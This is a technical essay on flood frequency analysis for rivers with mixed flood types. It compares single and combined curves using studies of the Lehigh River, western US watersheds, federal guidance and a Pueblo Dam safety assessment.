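At most gauges, the standard method, which fits a log-Pearson III curve to all the annual peaks, gave the lowest estimate of the 100-year flood among Breverman's six methods. In *Addressing Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analyses*, a conference paper on the same river, Breverman, Bartles and colleagues report that the combined and standard estimates of the 50-year and 100-year floods differed by 9% to 85%. The combined estimate was higher at most gauges. At the two gauges furthest upstream, it was lower than the standard estimate for moderate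 floods but much higher for the 50-year and 100-year floods, so the curves crossed as they do on the invented river.

Some of this difference may come from the different information the two methods used rather than from sorting. The standard fit averaged each gauge's own skew with a regional skew of 0.165, while the separate fits used only the gauge's own data. At Bethlehem, the lowest of the five gauges on the river, the annual peaks had a skew of 0.706. Replacing that with 0.165 would lower the estimated 100-year flood by about 18% if nothing else changed, and using a weighted average of the two would lower it by somewhat less.

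The methods also treated old floods differently. At Bethlehem, the floods of May 1942 and August 1955 were the largest since at least 1786. The standard fit accounted for this history, but the ranks of the cyclone floods depended on the length of the gauge record. Breverman and colleagues acknowledge that the great cyclone floods are probably rarer than their ranks imply. If the 1955 flood remained the largest for another 200 years, for example, its estimated yearly chance would be much lower.

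Even the choice of ranking formula makes a large difference. The conference paper gives the i-th largest cyclone flood in N years a yearly chance of i/(N + 1). The thesis multiplies the share of annual peaks that cyclones caused by (i − 0.44)/(n + 0.12), where n is the number of cyclone floods. For a gauge with 80 years of record and eight cyclone floods, the largest is an 81-year flood under the first formula and a 145-year flood under the second.

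There is still some evidence that the standard curve is too low on this river. At three of the five gauges, the ranked annual peaks lie well above the curve at the 50-year and 100-year levels, and those ranks do allow for historical floods. But the gauges recorded many of the same storms, so they provide much less evidence than gauges on five separate rivers would.

Sorting lowered the estimated 100-year flood at three gauges when Breverman fitted generalized Pareto curves to all floods above a threshold instead of only the annual peaks. Mixing several types of flood can give a record a heavier tail than the individual types have. Hirschboeck's *Hydroclimatically-Defined Mixed Distributions* (1987) illustrated a related effect by combining two symmetric distributions into a skewed one. At Stoddartsville, the smallest gauge, the shape parameter was 0.50 for the unsorted floods, 0.43 for rain-on-snow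 and 0.25 for rainfall. With a shape parameter of 0.50, each tenfold increase in return period eventually makes the flood about three times larger, compared with less than twice for 0.25. A single curve can therefore also overestimate rare floods, depending on which floods the analyst fits it to and how.

Breverman also tried a simpler split, into a winter season from December to March and a summer season for the rest of the year. This left more floods in each group, but it put the cyclone floods together with ordinary summer rain. It also misclassified some events, such as an October 1977 flood that involved snow, according to the storm reports, but was classed as rainfall because of its date. The fitted curves also changed, with skews between 0.01 and 0.31 for winter floods, compared with 0.54 to 1.33 for rain-on-snow floods.

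### What the federal manuals say about mixed populations

In 1976, USWRC allowed separate curves only when the floods had distinct and generally independent causes. Engineers were not to split floods by calendar period unless different weather conditions clearly caused the floods in each period. They could fit the standard distribution to each group, but they could not use the published regional skews, because those came from floods that had not been sorted by cause.

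Bulletin 17B, the 1982 edition, again allowed separate curves for different types of event. The USGS copy covers mixed populations among the data assumptions and in the chapter on determining the frequency curve, but it also lists the identification and treatment of mixed distributions for future study.

The next edition, Bulletin 17C, came out in 2018. England and colleagues based its changes partly on four items from the 1982 list of future work. They introduced a way to use floods whose size is known only as a range, a new fitting algorithm, a better test for unusually low peaks and improved confidence intervals. They kept the log-Pearson III distribution, and mixed distributions stayed on the list of future studies. According to Breverman, the manuals give no quantitative guidance on how to classify floods by type or use those types in a frequency analysis.

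Engineers had the means to combine curves during those decades. The National Engineering Handbook's *Selected Statistical Methods* (2000) includes a worked example of a mixed distribution split into separate curves. The Hydrologic Engineering Center's *HEC-SSP Users Manual*, written while Bulletin 17B was still in force, lists curve combination among the functions of the Corps' standard flood software. Combining the curves takes one line of arithmetic once an engineer has a sound curve for each flood type, but the manuals gave much less help with obtaining those curves.

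### A weighted mixture on 43 western rivers

Barth, Villarini and White (2019), in *Accounting for Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analysis*, tried to fill this gap with a method close to Bulletin 17C. They studied 43 gauges in the western United States, where atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of very moist air) cause many floods. They divided the annual peaks into those caused by atmospheric rivers and all others, fitted a curve to each group, and combined the curves, weighting each by its group's share of the annual peaks. This additive mixture, unlike the product rule, needs only the annual peaks and their causes, with no data on smaller floods in the same year.

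The weights are also estimates. If 25 of 50 annual peaks came from atmospheric rivers, the true share could easily be 43% or 57%. Barth and colleagues used simulation to include this uncertainty in the confidence intervals, along with the usual error from fitting curves to short records.

The single curve and the weighted mixture were similar at 34 of the 43 gauges and differed notably in the upper tail at the other nine. The mixture fitted the largest floods best where the skews of the two groups differed markedly from that of the single record, or where the analysts had identified unusually low peaks. Such peaks can distort the fit even on a river with only one flood type, so not every improvement came from separating the causes.

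The mixture's confidence intervals tended to be wider in both tails, mainly because each of its curves was fitted to fewer floods. The single curve's intervals were narrower, but they were calculated on the assumption that one curve was right for the river. An engineer who compared only the widths would prefer the single curve even at the nine gauges where the choice matters.

These gauges were also well suited to sorting floods by cause, because each had at least 50 annual peaks, including at least 25 from atmospheric rivers. Most gauges on the Lehigh had fewer than ten cyclone floods. If eight of 80 annual peaks come from cyclones, the standard error of their share is about a third of the share, compared with about a seventh when 25 of 50 peaks come from atmospheric rivers. The frequency curve for the cyclone floods would be even more uncertain.

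### Why engineers kept the single curve

Part of the answer is that, as Breverman notes, USGS peak-flow records typically do not give the cause of a flood, apart from a code that can mark snowmelt, hurricanes, ice jams or the failure of a debris dam.

Christensen and Hayes studied the Elkhorn River in Nebraska, where both snowmelt and rain cause floods. They didn't have the time or money to sort every flood at every gauge by cause, so they counted January to March as the snowmelt season and the rest of the year as the rainfall season. To check this split, they used temperature records to classify 14 February and March floods at the West Point gauge. Seven were snowmelt floods, five were rain-on-snow and two came from rain alone, so the calendar gave the wrong type for two of the 14. They accepted the split, although a calendar is most likely to misclassify floods near the seasonal boundary.

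The analysts had not planned to separate the floods by cause until March 2019, when heavy rain fell on a record snowpack over ground frozen by a very cold February. With the resulting flood in the record, no single curve gave a realistic fit at West Point. Separate curves for snowmelt and rainfall fitted better. The need for a second curve became apparent only after the extreme flood, too late for anyone who had relied on the old estimate.

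Separating flood types can also be unnecessary for estimating flows. At Glendive, Montana, ice jams on the Yellowstone River have repeatedly threatened the town's levee, so the engineers considered separate curves from the start. The combined curve was nearly identical to the single one, because ice jams raise the water level by blocking the channel when flows are fairly low, and almost all of the largest flows came in summer. The engineers still found the ice-season curve useful for modelling ice jams.

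Even when the causes are known, splitting a record by flood type leaves a smaller sample in each group and means losing the usual remedy for small samples. The federal method averages a gauge's own skew with a regional one, but the regional values come from floods of all types combined. Christensen and Hayes advise against using them for separate flood types, for the same reason USWRC gave in 1976. For the Elkhorn, they calculated new regional skews for snowmelt and rainfall floods from 14 gauges. Breverman had no such values for the Lehigh and used each gauge's own skew, which is the quantity estimated least accurately from short records.

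Splitting the record also leaves gaps, because each year's annual peak goes into one group and the other group has no value for that year. Christensen and Hayes filled these gaps with 15-minute flow measurements where they existed, and otherwise with peaks estimated from daily averages. At Glendive, they could also use a downstream gauge whose floods closely matched those at the site. Where none of these was available, they recorded only that the missing flood must have been too small for anyone to notice.

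Federal agencies also want one method that everyone applies in the same way. England and colleagues explain that many levels of government and private companies manage rivers together and need consistent estimates. Competent engineers could sort the same floods differently. On the Lehigh, one might use Breverman's 250 km cutoff and another the 500 km cutoff of Smith and colleagues. With so few cyclone floods, moving one or two between groups could change the 100-year estimate. Two towns on the same river could then have different flood maps and struggle to explain why to homeowners. Using a single curve avoids this dispute, but all the towns that use it may have the same error.

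### The federal flood-typing project

The USGS and the Corps are now working on a common way to classify floods by cause. They are in the last year of a four-year agreement with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national flood insurance programme and wants better estimates of flood risk. USGS says the work involves classifying past floods and comparing statistical methods that use the classification.

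The project divides the country into the mountainous West, the central plains and the humid East. Each region has two pilot watersheds, one for developing the methods and one for checking them. This avoids the weakness of the Lehigh test, which used the same hand-classified floods for both.

Hamshaw and others published the classification method in 2026. It describes each annual flood in several ways instead of giving it a single label:

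- the flood type, which is rainfall, snowmelt or a mixture such as rain-on-snow;
- the condition of the basin beforehand, such as saturated or frozen ground, an ice jam or a recent wildfire;
- the storm type, such as an atmospheric river, a mid-latitude cyclone or a tropical storm and its remnants.

The method also allows for features particular to a basin. If several weather systems contributed to a flood, the experts choose the dominant one where they can. The flood's description can still record both a hurricane and ground already soaked by an earlier storm. This detail is useful for later research, but a frequency analysis has to put each flood into one group, and making a group for every combination of labels would leave almost no floods in each group.

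Specialists from the two agencies classified the floods by hand at three long-term gauges in each watershed, 18 gauges in all. They used daily weather maps, historical reports and gridded data on rain, snow and temperature. USGS acknowledges that expert judgement is hard to reproduce and to extend to thousands of gauges. The hand-classified floods are therefore meant as a benchmark for testing semi-automatic methods.

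In *Flood Typing and Mixed Population Study*, Awasthi and Archfield (2025), at North Carolina State University and the USGS, compare five statistical methods for mixed records, first on artificial data and then on selected US rivers. They can test accuracy directly on the artificial data because they know the true 100-year flood. They examine when a river needs a mixed model, how classification by experts compares with classification by an algorithm that uses only the data, and which model gives the best estimates at different return periods.

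The first of these questions matters a great deal in practice because separate curves made little difference at Glendive and at 34 of the 43 western gauges. A rule that identified in advance the rivers where they do matter would save most of the work of sorting floods by cause. USGS and the Corps are using the new flood labels to compare statistical methods in the pilot watersheds, and they intend the results to support national guidance.

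## The US Mountain West: how often and how far one curve misjudges rare floods

Separate curves changed the 100-year estimates on the Lehigh River but made almost no difference at Glendive, so we can't tell from one river how common the problem is. In *Diverse Physical Processes Drive Upper-Tail Flood Quantiles in the US Mountain West*, Yu, Wright and Davenport (2022) estimated rare floods in 308 watersheds, first from a single curve fitted to all floods, then from separate curves for rainfall, snowmelt and rain-on-snow floods, combined with the product rule. The two estimates of the 10-year flood generally agreed within 5%. For the 200-year flood, they differed by more than 5% in 223 watersheds, and the combined curve usually gave the higher estimate.

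### Sorting the floods by rain and melt

The flood records came from an updated version of the dataset in *Flood Size Increases Nonlinearly Across the Western United States* (Davenport, Herrera-Estrada and colleagues, 2020). The dataset uses USGS gauges west of 105°W, roughly the longitude of Denver, and excludes rivers with large reservoirs upstream because dam operators would have altered the floods. The longest records run from 1980 to 2020.

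Davenport and colleagues searched each record for peaks in the daily average flow, at least seven days apart. They then added up the rain and snowmelt over the eight days ending on the day of each peak. No gauge measures snowmelt across a whole watershed, so they took it from a computer model of the land surface that runs on weather data. The two totals decide the type:

- A rainfall flood has more than 10 mm of rain and less than 5 mm of melt.
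- A snowmelt flood has more than 10 mm of melt and less than 5 mm of rain.
- A rain-on-snow flood has more than 5 mm of each.

Some peaks fit none of these types, such as one that followed 8 mm of rain and no melt. The rules also label a large spring melt with 6 mm of drizzle as rain-on-snow, although the drizzle contributed almost nothing. Hydrologists could check labels like these against floods that experts have classified by hand. USGS's *Manual Flood Type Classifications for Select U.S. River Basins* covers six basins, including two in the West, Puget Sound and the Upper Colorado.

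The original dataset had 410 watersheds. Yu and colleagues removed 28 with too few floods and 74 in which the sizes of successive peaks were correlated, which left 308. For each watershed, they took the largest floods, about as many as there were years in the record, first across all types and then for each type separately. The samples averaged 37 floods for the single curve, 37 for rainfall, 35 for snowmelt and 36 for rain-on-snow. They dropped any type with fewer than 20 floods.

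They fitted a generalized Pareto curve to each sample and repeated the comparison with log-Pearson III. Each sample has about one flood per year, so the flow that one flood in 200 exceeds is roughly the 200-year flood for that type.

Of the 308 watersheds, 199 had enough floods of all three types, 82 had enough of two and 27 had enough of only one, which was rainfall. So 281 watersheds, or 91%, had at least two types. (NSF's *Scientists discover uncertainties in flood risk estimates*, a news release, gives 64% as the share with two or three types, but that is the share with all three.)

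The 91% is high partly because Davenport and colleagues included only watersheds with at least one peak of each type. Yu and colleagues count 69 watersheds that had only one type and were left out. If all 69 had passed the other checks, the share with at least two types would have been 75%. But 65 of them were on the Pacific coast or at low elevation in Arizona. The dataset includes virtually all the gauged watersheds above 500 metres, so nearly every record in the mountains themselves is mixed.

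### How the three types differ

On average, the snowmelt curves had negative shape parameters, meaning a bounded tail, while the rainfall curves generally had positive ones. Yu and colleagues also plotted the largest flood of each type against drainage area and drew a line along the top of the points. The largest snowmelt floods were roughly a quarter the size of the largest floods involving rain.

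That gap mostly disappears in watersheds larger than about 2,000 square kilometres, where few floods of the other two types exceed the snowmelt line. Yu and colleagues suggest that a storm usually covers only part of such a large area. Snow can also keep melting for weeks. In the coldest watersheds, where at least 80% of November-to-March precipitation falls as snow, Davenport and colleagues found that the highest precipitation rate exceeded the highest melt rate in 93% of watersheds over one day, but in only 29% over eight days. A large, cold watershed that takes several days to drain can therefore get its biggest floods from melting snow.

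The rain and melt figures appear to differ less than the floods do. The highest one-day totals in any grid cell were 415 mm of rain and 285 mm of melt. But the melt figure comes from the land surface model, and melting that much ice in a day would take about 1,100 watts per square metre, averaged over the day, which is far more than sunlight can supply. Warm wind and rain can add heat, but the model may still overestimate the most extreme melt.

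### How often the two methods disagreed

The table shows in how many watersheds the combined curve's 200-year flood was higher than, close to, or lower than the single curve's.

| Combined curve compared with single curve | Generalized Pareto | Log-Pearson III |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% higher | 177 (57%) | 229 (74%) |
| Within 5% | 85 (28%) | 62 (20%) |
| More than 5% lower | 46 (15%) | 17 (6%) |

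These counts include the watersheds with only one flood type to fit, where the methods would be expected to differ little. Log-Pearson III, the distribution in the federal manual, gave larger differences than the generalized Pareto. This comparison doesn't test the full federal method, which uses each year's highest instantaneous flow, a regional skew and a check for unusually low peaks.

The size of the gap is less clear than its direction. Yu and colleagues also write that the combined estimate of the 200-year flood was 50–150% higher for most watersheds, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts. Most of the 308 watersheds would be at least 155, but the combined estimate was more than 5% higher in only 177, so it would have to be more than 50% higher in nearly all of those. They may have meant most of the watersheds where the combined estimate was higher. The counts are safer to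 rely on, and they support only the claim that the combined estimate was higher in more than half of the watersheds, in some of them by a wide margin.

Agreement at 10 years, about as far as a few decades of data can check a curve, was no guide to agreement at 200.

The methods agreed at long return periods in two situations. On the Thompson River in Montana, the three flood types have similar distributions, so separating them makes little difference. On the Sauk River in Washington, rainfall floods are always larger than the other two types, so the single curve is in effect a rainfall curve. Differences were also small in watersheds with an average winter temperature above 5°C, where snow rarely builds up. Elsewhere, Yu and colleagues found large differences across the whole range of elevations and climates, so neither elevation nor climate would give an engineer a simple rule for which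 cold rivers need separate curves.

### The Gallatin and the Chiwawa

The Gallatin River in Montana and the Chiwawa River in Washington both have all three flood types. On both rivers, the combined and single curves are close up to about the 10-year or 20-year flood, but the combined curve is much higher from the 100-year flood on.

On the Gallatin, a flow of 300 cubic metres per second has a return period of about 70 years under the combined curve and more than 500 years under the single curve. Suppose an engineer designs a bridge to withstand that flow and expects it to stand for 50 years. The chance of a larger flood in that time is less than 10% under the single curve but about 51% under the combined curve.

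Snowmelt floods dominate the upper tail on the Gallatin, whose watershed lies at about 2,400 metres, while rainfall floods dominate it on the Chiwawa, at about 1,400 metres. The regional map shows the same pattern, with rainfall most important along the Pacific coast, snowmelt in the Rocky Mountains and rain-on-snow in places throughout the region. But rainfall can dominate the tail even above 3,000 metres. Rain causes the worst floods across the region as a whole, but an engineer who assumed the same of every river would prepare for the wrong type on the Gallatin, so the analyst has to compare the types at each site.

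The Gallatin result is also a little puzzling, because the sample for the single curve contains the river's largest floods of every type and so should include the same great snowmelt floods that shape the upper end of the snowmelt curve. The curves differ because the rest of the single sample consists of the next largest floods of any type, while the rest of the snowmelt sample consists of smaller snowmelt floods. That may be the right comparison if all snowmelt floods follow one distribution. But for a type that seldom produces large floods, a sample of 37 can include quite ordinary flows, which then help to set the slope of the tail. England and colleagues warned that small floods can influence ordinary single-curve fits in the same way.

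### Why one curve can also be too high

In 46 watersheds, the single generalized Pareto curve gave a 200-year flood more than 5% larger than the combined curve did. The single curve's shape parameter in these watersheds was generally larger than that of any individual flood type, much as at Stoddartsville on the Lehigh. Yu and colleagues call this physically unreasonable and attribute it to mixing unlike samples.

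They call the effect "skew separation", a term that originally described differences between gauges. In 1975, Matalas, Slack and Wallis divided the 48 contiguous states into 14 regions. In every region, skewness varied more from gauge to gauge than it did in simulations with any of seven common distributions. Rossi and colleagues later found similar excess variation in Italy.

Dawdy and Gupta (1995), in *Multiscaling and skew separation in regional floods*, showed that mixing regions produces this excess only if the regions differ in skewness. In four regions of western Washington, floods differ by a factor of up to three for the same drainage area. Multiplying every flood by three leaves the skewness unchanged, so combining those regions adds no extra variation. Where rain causes most floods, skewness tends to change with the size of the watershed, even within one uniform region, and Dawdy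 and Gupta traced much of the excess to this change.

The effect in the 46 watersheds arises within a single record, and a simple calculation can reproduce it. The calculation uses three invented rivers, each with an average of one flood a year above some threshold. Small floods exceed the threshold by 100 cubic metres per second on average and large floods by 300, and both types have exponential tails. The rivers differ only in the share of large floods. The table shows what a single generalized Pareto curve would give if fitted to an endless record with L-moments, the method Yu and colleagues used. The errors are in the flood's height above the threshold.

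| Share of large floods | Fitted shape parameter | Error at 10 years | Error at 200 years | Error at 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | +3% | −8% | −20% |
| 20% | 0.21 | +2% | −4% | +7% |
| 50% | 0.22 | −5% | +14% | +37% |

Both flood types have a true shape parameter of zero, but the single curve's shape parameter is positive on all three rivers because the large floods look like a long tail on the small ones. The fitted tail still rises too slowly when only one flood in 20 is large, and it rises too fast when half are. At high flows, the true curve is close to a plain exponential, as in the TCEV, while the fitted curve keeps getting steeper.

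A single curve is therefore most likely to underestimate rare floods where the dangerous type is rare, as hurricanes are on the Lehigh. Where the dangerous type is common, a single curve can overestimate them and lead to a bridge that costs more than necessary.

### How much of the gap comes from short records

No watershed in the study has more than 41 years of data, so the true 200-year floods are unknown. The comparison shows how far the two models disagree, but not which is closer to the truth.

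Yu and colleagues acknowledge that 20 to 41 floods is a small sample for estimating a tail. When they repeated the fits with samples of different sizes, the shape parameters stayed similar, but the estimates of the 100-year flood were uncertain. They advise against using their results for decisions about particular sites.

With 37 floods and a true shape parameter of zero, the L-moment estimate of the shape has a standard error of about 0.19. An analyst who gets the mean right but estimates the shape as 0.2 will overestimate the 200-year flood's excess over the threshold by about 42%. An estimate of −0.2 makes it about 26% too low. Both errors are much larger than a 5% difference between two curves on one river.

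Across many rivers, overestimates and underestimates should partly cancel, but the product rule can bias the results upwards. At high flows, the flood type with the heaviest fitted tail accounts for most of the estimated risk, so fitting one tail too heavy affects the result more than fitting another too light.

Suppose a river has three flood types that are in fact identical. Each produces one flood a year above the threshold, and the excess is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 cubic metres per second. The true 200-year flood is then 640 cubic metres per second above the threshold. If the three fitted curves have shape parameters of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 by chance, the combined curve gives 775, which is 21% too high. Some of the 177 watersheds could therefore be in the "higher" group even if separating their floods gained nothing.

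An analyst could estimate the size of this effect by generating artificial records in which all three types are alike, running both methods on them and counting how often the combined curve comes out higher. The paper's checks varied the sample size instead. Awasthi and Archfield's comparison of methods on artificial data is better suited to estimating the effect.

An analyst could also test the curves on real records, much as in the regional argument for the Italian rivers. If the curves are right, 308 watersheds with about 37 years of records each should have roughly 57 floods above the 200-year level for their river. The analyst could fit both kinds of curve to half of each record and count the exceedances in the other half. The count would be noisy because one storm can flood many rivers, but a method whose estimates were 50% too low across most of the region should still do visibly worse.

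Two other features of the study probably affect the size of the gap:

- Dropping types with fewer than 20 floods could lower the combined estimate, because the single curve still includes those floods. Yu and colleagues found that the dropped floods were generally much smaller than the ones they kept. They consider rain-on-snow the only type for which the rule could have hidden an important flood, and it was missing from 27 watersheds.
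- Daily average flows hide part of the difference between types. A rain flood can rise and fall within hours, so its highest instantaneous flow exceeds the daily average by more than that of a snowmelt flood does. Yu and colleagues therefore expect larger gaps in the instantaneous peaks that engineers normally use.

*Accounting for mixed populations in flood frequency analysis* found that the curves differed notably at only nine of 43 western gauges. This seemingly more reassuring result is not directly comparable, because the study used longer records, split the floods into two groups instead of three, and counted "notable" differences, a looser standard than 5%. Both studies found that the choice of method matters on only some rivers, but they don't settle what share of western rivers that is.

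### Different storms within the rainfall type

Rainfall floods in the West themselves come from different types of storm. In winter, atmospheric rivers bring much of the heaviest rain to the Pacific coast, while late-summer monsoon storms cause floods in the semi-arid Southwest. Yu and colleagues could have split rainfall and rain-on-snow floods by storm type, but this would have left even fewer floods in each sample.

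Barth, Villarini and colleagues had already mapped one of these storm types across the region in *Mixed populations and annual flood frequency estimates in the western United States* (2017). They used 1,375 gauges with at least 30 years of data and worked out what share of the annual peaks atmospheric rivers had caused:

| Area | Share of annual peaks from atmospheric rivers |
|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest and northern California coast | about 80–100% |
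| Central Columbia basin, Sierra Nevada, central and southern California coast, central Arizona | 30–70% |
| Eastern Montana, Wyoming, Utah, Colorado, New Mexico | almost none |

Separating atmospheric-river floods from the rest would help little in the first and last of these areas, because nearly all the annual peaks there fall in one category. It could matter in the middle group, where each category might have enough peaks to fit a curve.

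Floods from atmospheric rivers alone vary widely in size. Konrad (2017) found that extreme daily runoff doubled, from 80 to 160 mm, as the flow of water vapour through an atmospheric river increased by two-thirds. The tail of a river's flood distribution can therefore be hard to estimate even if all its annual peaks come from this one storm type.

### When the mix of types changes

Frequency analysis normally assumes that past floods represent future ones. Warming could make that assumption false in the West by changing how often each type of flood occurs, even if floods of each type stayed the same size. Yu and colleagues expect that as the snowpack shrinks at low elevations, rainfall will replace rain-on-snow as the source of the largest floods there. At high elevations, more precipitation will fall as rain, and rainfall or rain-on-snow may replace snowmelt as the source.

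Davenport and colleagues compared storms within the same watershed to estimate how the share of precipitation falling as rain affects streamflow. For the same total precipitation, an all-rain storm delivers twice as much liquid water as one that is half snow, but it raises the river about 2.4 times as much. They conclude that larger rainfall and rain-on-snow floods could more than offset smaller snowmelt floods. Most of their watersheds showed no significant change between 1980 and 2016 in the share of winter precipitation falling as rain, so for many rivers this is still a projection.

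A change in the mix of flood types can leave moderately rare floods almost unaffected while making the rarest much more frequent. On a hypothetical river, snowmelt floods exceed the 100-year level at a rate of 0.006 a year and rain floods at 0.004. For the 500-year level, the rates are 0.0002 and 0.0018. If rain floods become twice as frequent and snowmelt floods half as frequent, the old 100-year flood becomes the 91-year flood, a change too small to detect without a very long gauge record, and the old 500-year flood becomes the 270-year flood.

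An analyst with a separate curve for each flood type can adjust each type's rate and recalculate, while an analyst with a single curve can only adjust the whole distribution. A trend fitted to all the annual peaks may also show little change, because a decline in one type can cancel an increase in another. Yu and colleagues think this cancellation may partly explain why researchers have found so little evidence of a climate-related increase in flooding.

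Bulletin 17C offers no guidance on how to account for changes over time when estimating floods, according to the USGS report *Peak Streamflow Trends in Iowa and Their Relation to Changes in Climate*. The federal flood-typing project may help, because USGS lists identifying changes in the proportion of flood types among its four priorities.

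## Pueblo Dam: a safety verdict that depends on the distribution

In the Mountain West, single and combined curves often gave different estimates of the 200-year flood. Dam engineers need estimates for much rarer floods, because a failed dam can kill hundreds of people. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Bureau of Reclamation, which owns about 370 dams and dikes in the western United States, needs estimates for floods with yearly chances from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100 million.

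Pueblo Dam, one of the Bureau's dams, stands on the Arkansas River just upstream of Pueblo, Colorado. Roop-Eckart, Sharma and colleagues assessed its safety with different flood curves in a 2021 preprint, *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments*. The dam may or may not meet the Bureau's safety standard when they use log-Pearson III, but it clearly fails when they use a mixture of two curves.

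### Two kinds of flood in the same season

The river drains about 12,000 square kilometres, from mountains above 4,000 metres down to the edge of the plains. Snowmelt causes most of the annual peak flows at Pueblo, and these are usually below 283 m³/s. In some years, a rainstorm over the lower basin causes a much larger flood. The largest on record, in June 1921, reached about 2,910 m³/s and killed more than 120 people.

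Snowmelt and rainstorms can both cause summer floods at Pueblo, so the two types cannot be separated by date. *Paleohydrologic bounds and extreme flood frequency of the Upper Arkansas River* (England, Godaire and colleagues, 2010) found that 28% of the annual peaks there came in June, 27% in July and 33% in August. Many of the peaks also have no recorded cause. Roop-Eckart and colleagues therefore could not fit a curve to each type, and instead used models that, like the TCEV, infer two components from unlabelled peaks.

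England and colleagues had 81 annual peaks from 1895 to 1975 and three earlier floods, in 1864, 1893 and 1894, known from historical accounts. Fieldwork in 2004 also gave them an upper limit on floods over roughly the last 785 years. They dug soil pits in the terraces beside the river, dated charcoal from the pits, and found that the soil on one terrace had lain undisturbed for 730 to 840 years. Using a hydraulic model, they estimated that a flood of about 4,250 m³/s would have covered that terrace deeply enough to erode it, so they concluded that no larger flood had occurred in that time. The 1921 flood would barely have reached the terrace.

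### Which curve fits best

Roop-Eckart and colleagues fitted six models by maximum likelihood, allowing for measurement errors in the flows. The best was the mixed generalized extreme value (GEV) model, a weighted sum of two GEV curves. It has seven parameters, three for each curve and one for the weight.

They compared the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. They also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which here adds about 4.4 points per parameter instead of 2.

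| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 2 | 1,082 | 1,087 |
| Log-Pearson III | 3 | 1,070 | 1,077 |
| GEV | 3 | 1,068 | 1,076 |
| TCEV | 4 | 1,066 | 1,076 |
| Mixed log-Pearson III | 7 | 1,064 | 1,081 |
| Mixed GEV | 7 | 1,027 | 1,044 |

The mixed GEV beats the TCEV by 39 AIC points and log-Pearson III by 43, even after the penalty for its extra parameters. Roop-Eckart and colleagues take this as confirmation that the record contains floods from more than one population.

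The other mixed models give that conclusion much less support. The mixed log-Pearson III also has two components and seven parameters, but it improves on the ordinary log-Pearson III by only six AIC points and is worse on BIC. The TCEV and the single GEV are nearly tied on BIC. If the mixed GEV scored so well only because the river has two kinds of flood, the mixed log-Pearson III should have gained more from its second component.

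One possible explanation is that GEV curves suit the snowmelt peaks better. Another is that one component has become very narrow around a few similar peaks, a known problem when fitting mixtures by maximum likelihood. The code is public, so other researchers could check the fitted components for this.

The scores also depend mostly on ordinary floods. A flow of 283 m³/s has a return period of about 11 years, so the 81-year gauge record should contain only about seven larger peaks. Adding the three historical floods gives roughly ten large floods for estimating the upper component. A model can gain many AIC points by fitting the snowmelt peaks more closely, without improving its estimates of the floods that threaten the dam.

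The mixed GEV was also hard to fit. Two searches from different random starting points gave results that differed by about 0.9%, so Roop-Eckart and colleagues ran two more and kept the best of the four. They report that the estimates of the 100-year and 1,000-year floods changed little between runs, but the floods that would overtop the dam are much rarer than these.

### From a flood curve to a safety verdict

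Engineers designed Pueblo Dam in the 1970s to pass the probable maximum flood, the largest they thought reasonably possible on the river. A later study estimated a larger maximum flood, one that would overtop the dam, so the Bureau needed to know how likely overtopping was.

Its standard allows an average of one death per 1,000 years. A separate study had estimated that a failure by overtopping would kill between 131 and 376 people, depending on whether it was day or night. Meeting the standard therefore requires a return period for overtopping of at least 131,000 years for the lower death toll and 376,000 years for the higher one.

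A flood curve gives only the return periods of peak flows, and whether a flood overtops the dam also depends on how much water arrives and how quickly the dam can release it. If inflow exceeds outflow by 5,000 m³/s for six hours, for example, the reservoir gains 108 million cubic metres, about a quarter of its total capacity. Roop-Eckart and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They took a flood hydrograph, which gives the flow at each moment of a flood, and multiplied all its flows by the same factor to reach a chosen peak.
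2. They routed this flood through the reservoir with the Bureau's own software. For each half-hour, it adds the inflow, subtracts the outflow at the current water level and calculates the new level.
3. They found the smallest peak at which the water rises over the top of the dam.
4. They read the return period of that peak from the flood curve.

They repeated this with three hydrographs: one from the 1921 flood, a general one for extreme floods in the region, and one from a computer simulation of extreme rainfall. All three last three days, but for a given peak the simulated flood brings the most water and the 1921 flood the least. The peak flow needed to overtop the dam therefore differs between hydrographs, so each flood curve gives three return periods for overtopping.

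The table compares the return periods that the two curves give to the same flow.

| Flow at Pueblo | Log-Pearson III (years) | Mixed GEV (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood of log-Pearson III | 100 | about 100 |
| 500-year flood of log-Pearson III | 500 | about 325 |
| 1,000-year flood of log-Pearson III | 1,000 | about 525 |
| Smallest of the three overtopping peaks | 119,000 | 25,000 |
| Largest of the three overtopping peaks | 663,000 | 44,000 |

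Under log-Pearson III, the dam could fail the standard, meet it or fall in the uncertain range between 131,000 and 376,000 years, depending on which of the three hydrographs is used. Under the mixed GEV, it fails with all three. The Bureau's limit is one death per 1,000 years. Log-Pearson III gives between 0.2 and 3.2 deaths over that period, and the mixed GEV gives between 3 and 15.

The two curves also differ in how much safety a higher dam would add. Going from the smallest overtopping peak to the largest multiplies the return period by 5.6 under log-Pearson III but by less than 1.8 under the mixed GEV, because its tail is heavier. If the mixed GEV is right, raising the dam to withstand a somewhat larger flood would reduce the risk much less than log-Pearson III implies.

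### How far the record can test the curves

The gauge record can't show which curve is right, because the two agree at the 100-year flood and differ mainly beyond it. The terrace record is almost ten times longer but still too short. The chance of the river going 785 years without exceeding log-Pearson III's 1,000-year flood is about 46% if log-Pearson III is right and 22% if the mixed GEV is right, so such a record would favour log-Pearson III only slightly. The safety standard concerns return periods 1,600 to 4,600 times as long as the gauge record.

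The 1921 flood seems to favour the heavier tail, but it may have been bad luck. Both curves underestimate it, the mixed GEV by less. In their 2010 analysis, England and colleagues estimated its return period as about 270 years from its rank and 1,600 years from a log-Pearson III curve. The historical record they used covers the 146 years from 1859 to 2004, and the chance of at least one 1,600-year flood in that time is about 9%.

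Roop-Eckart and colleagues also write that the mixed GEV underestimates the flood limit from the terrace. England and colleagues found only that the river had not exceeded this limit of 4,250 m³/s, so a curve that puts the 785-year flood below it is consistent with their finding. The low estimate would be a fault if the river had reached the limit.

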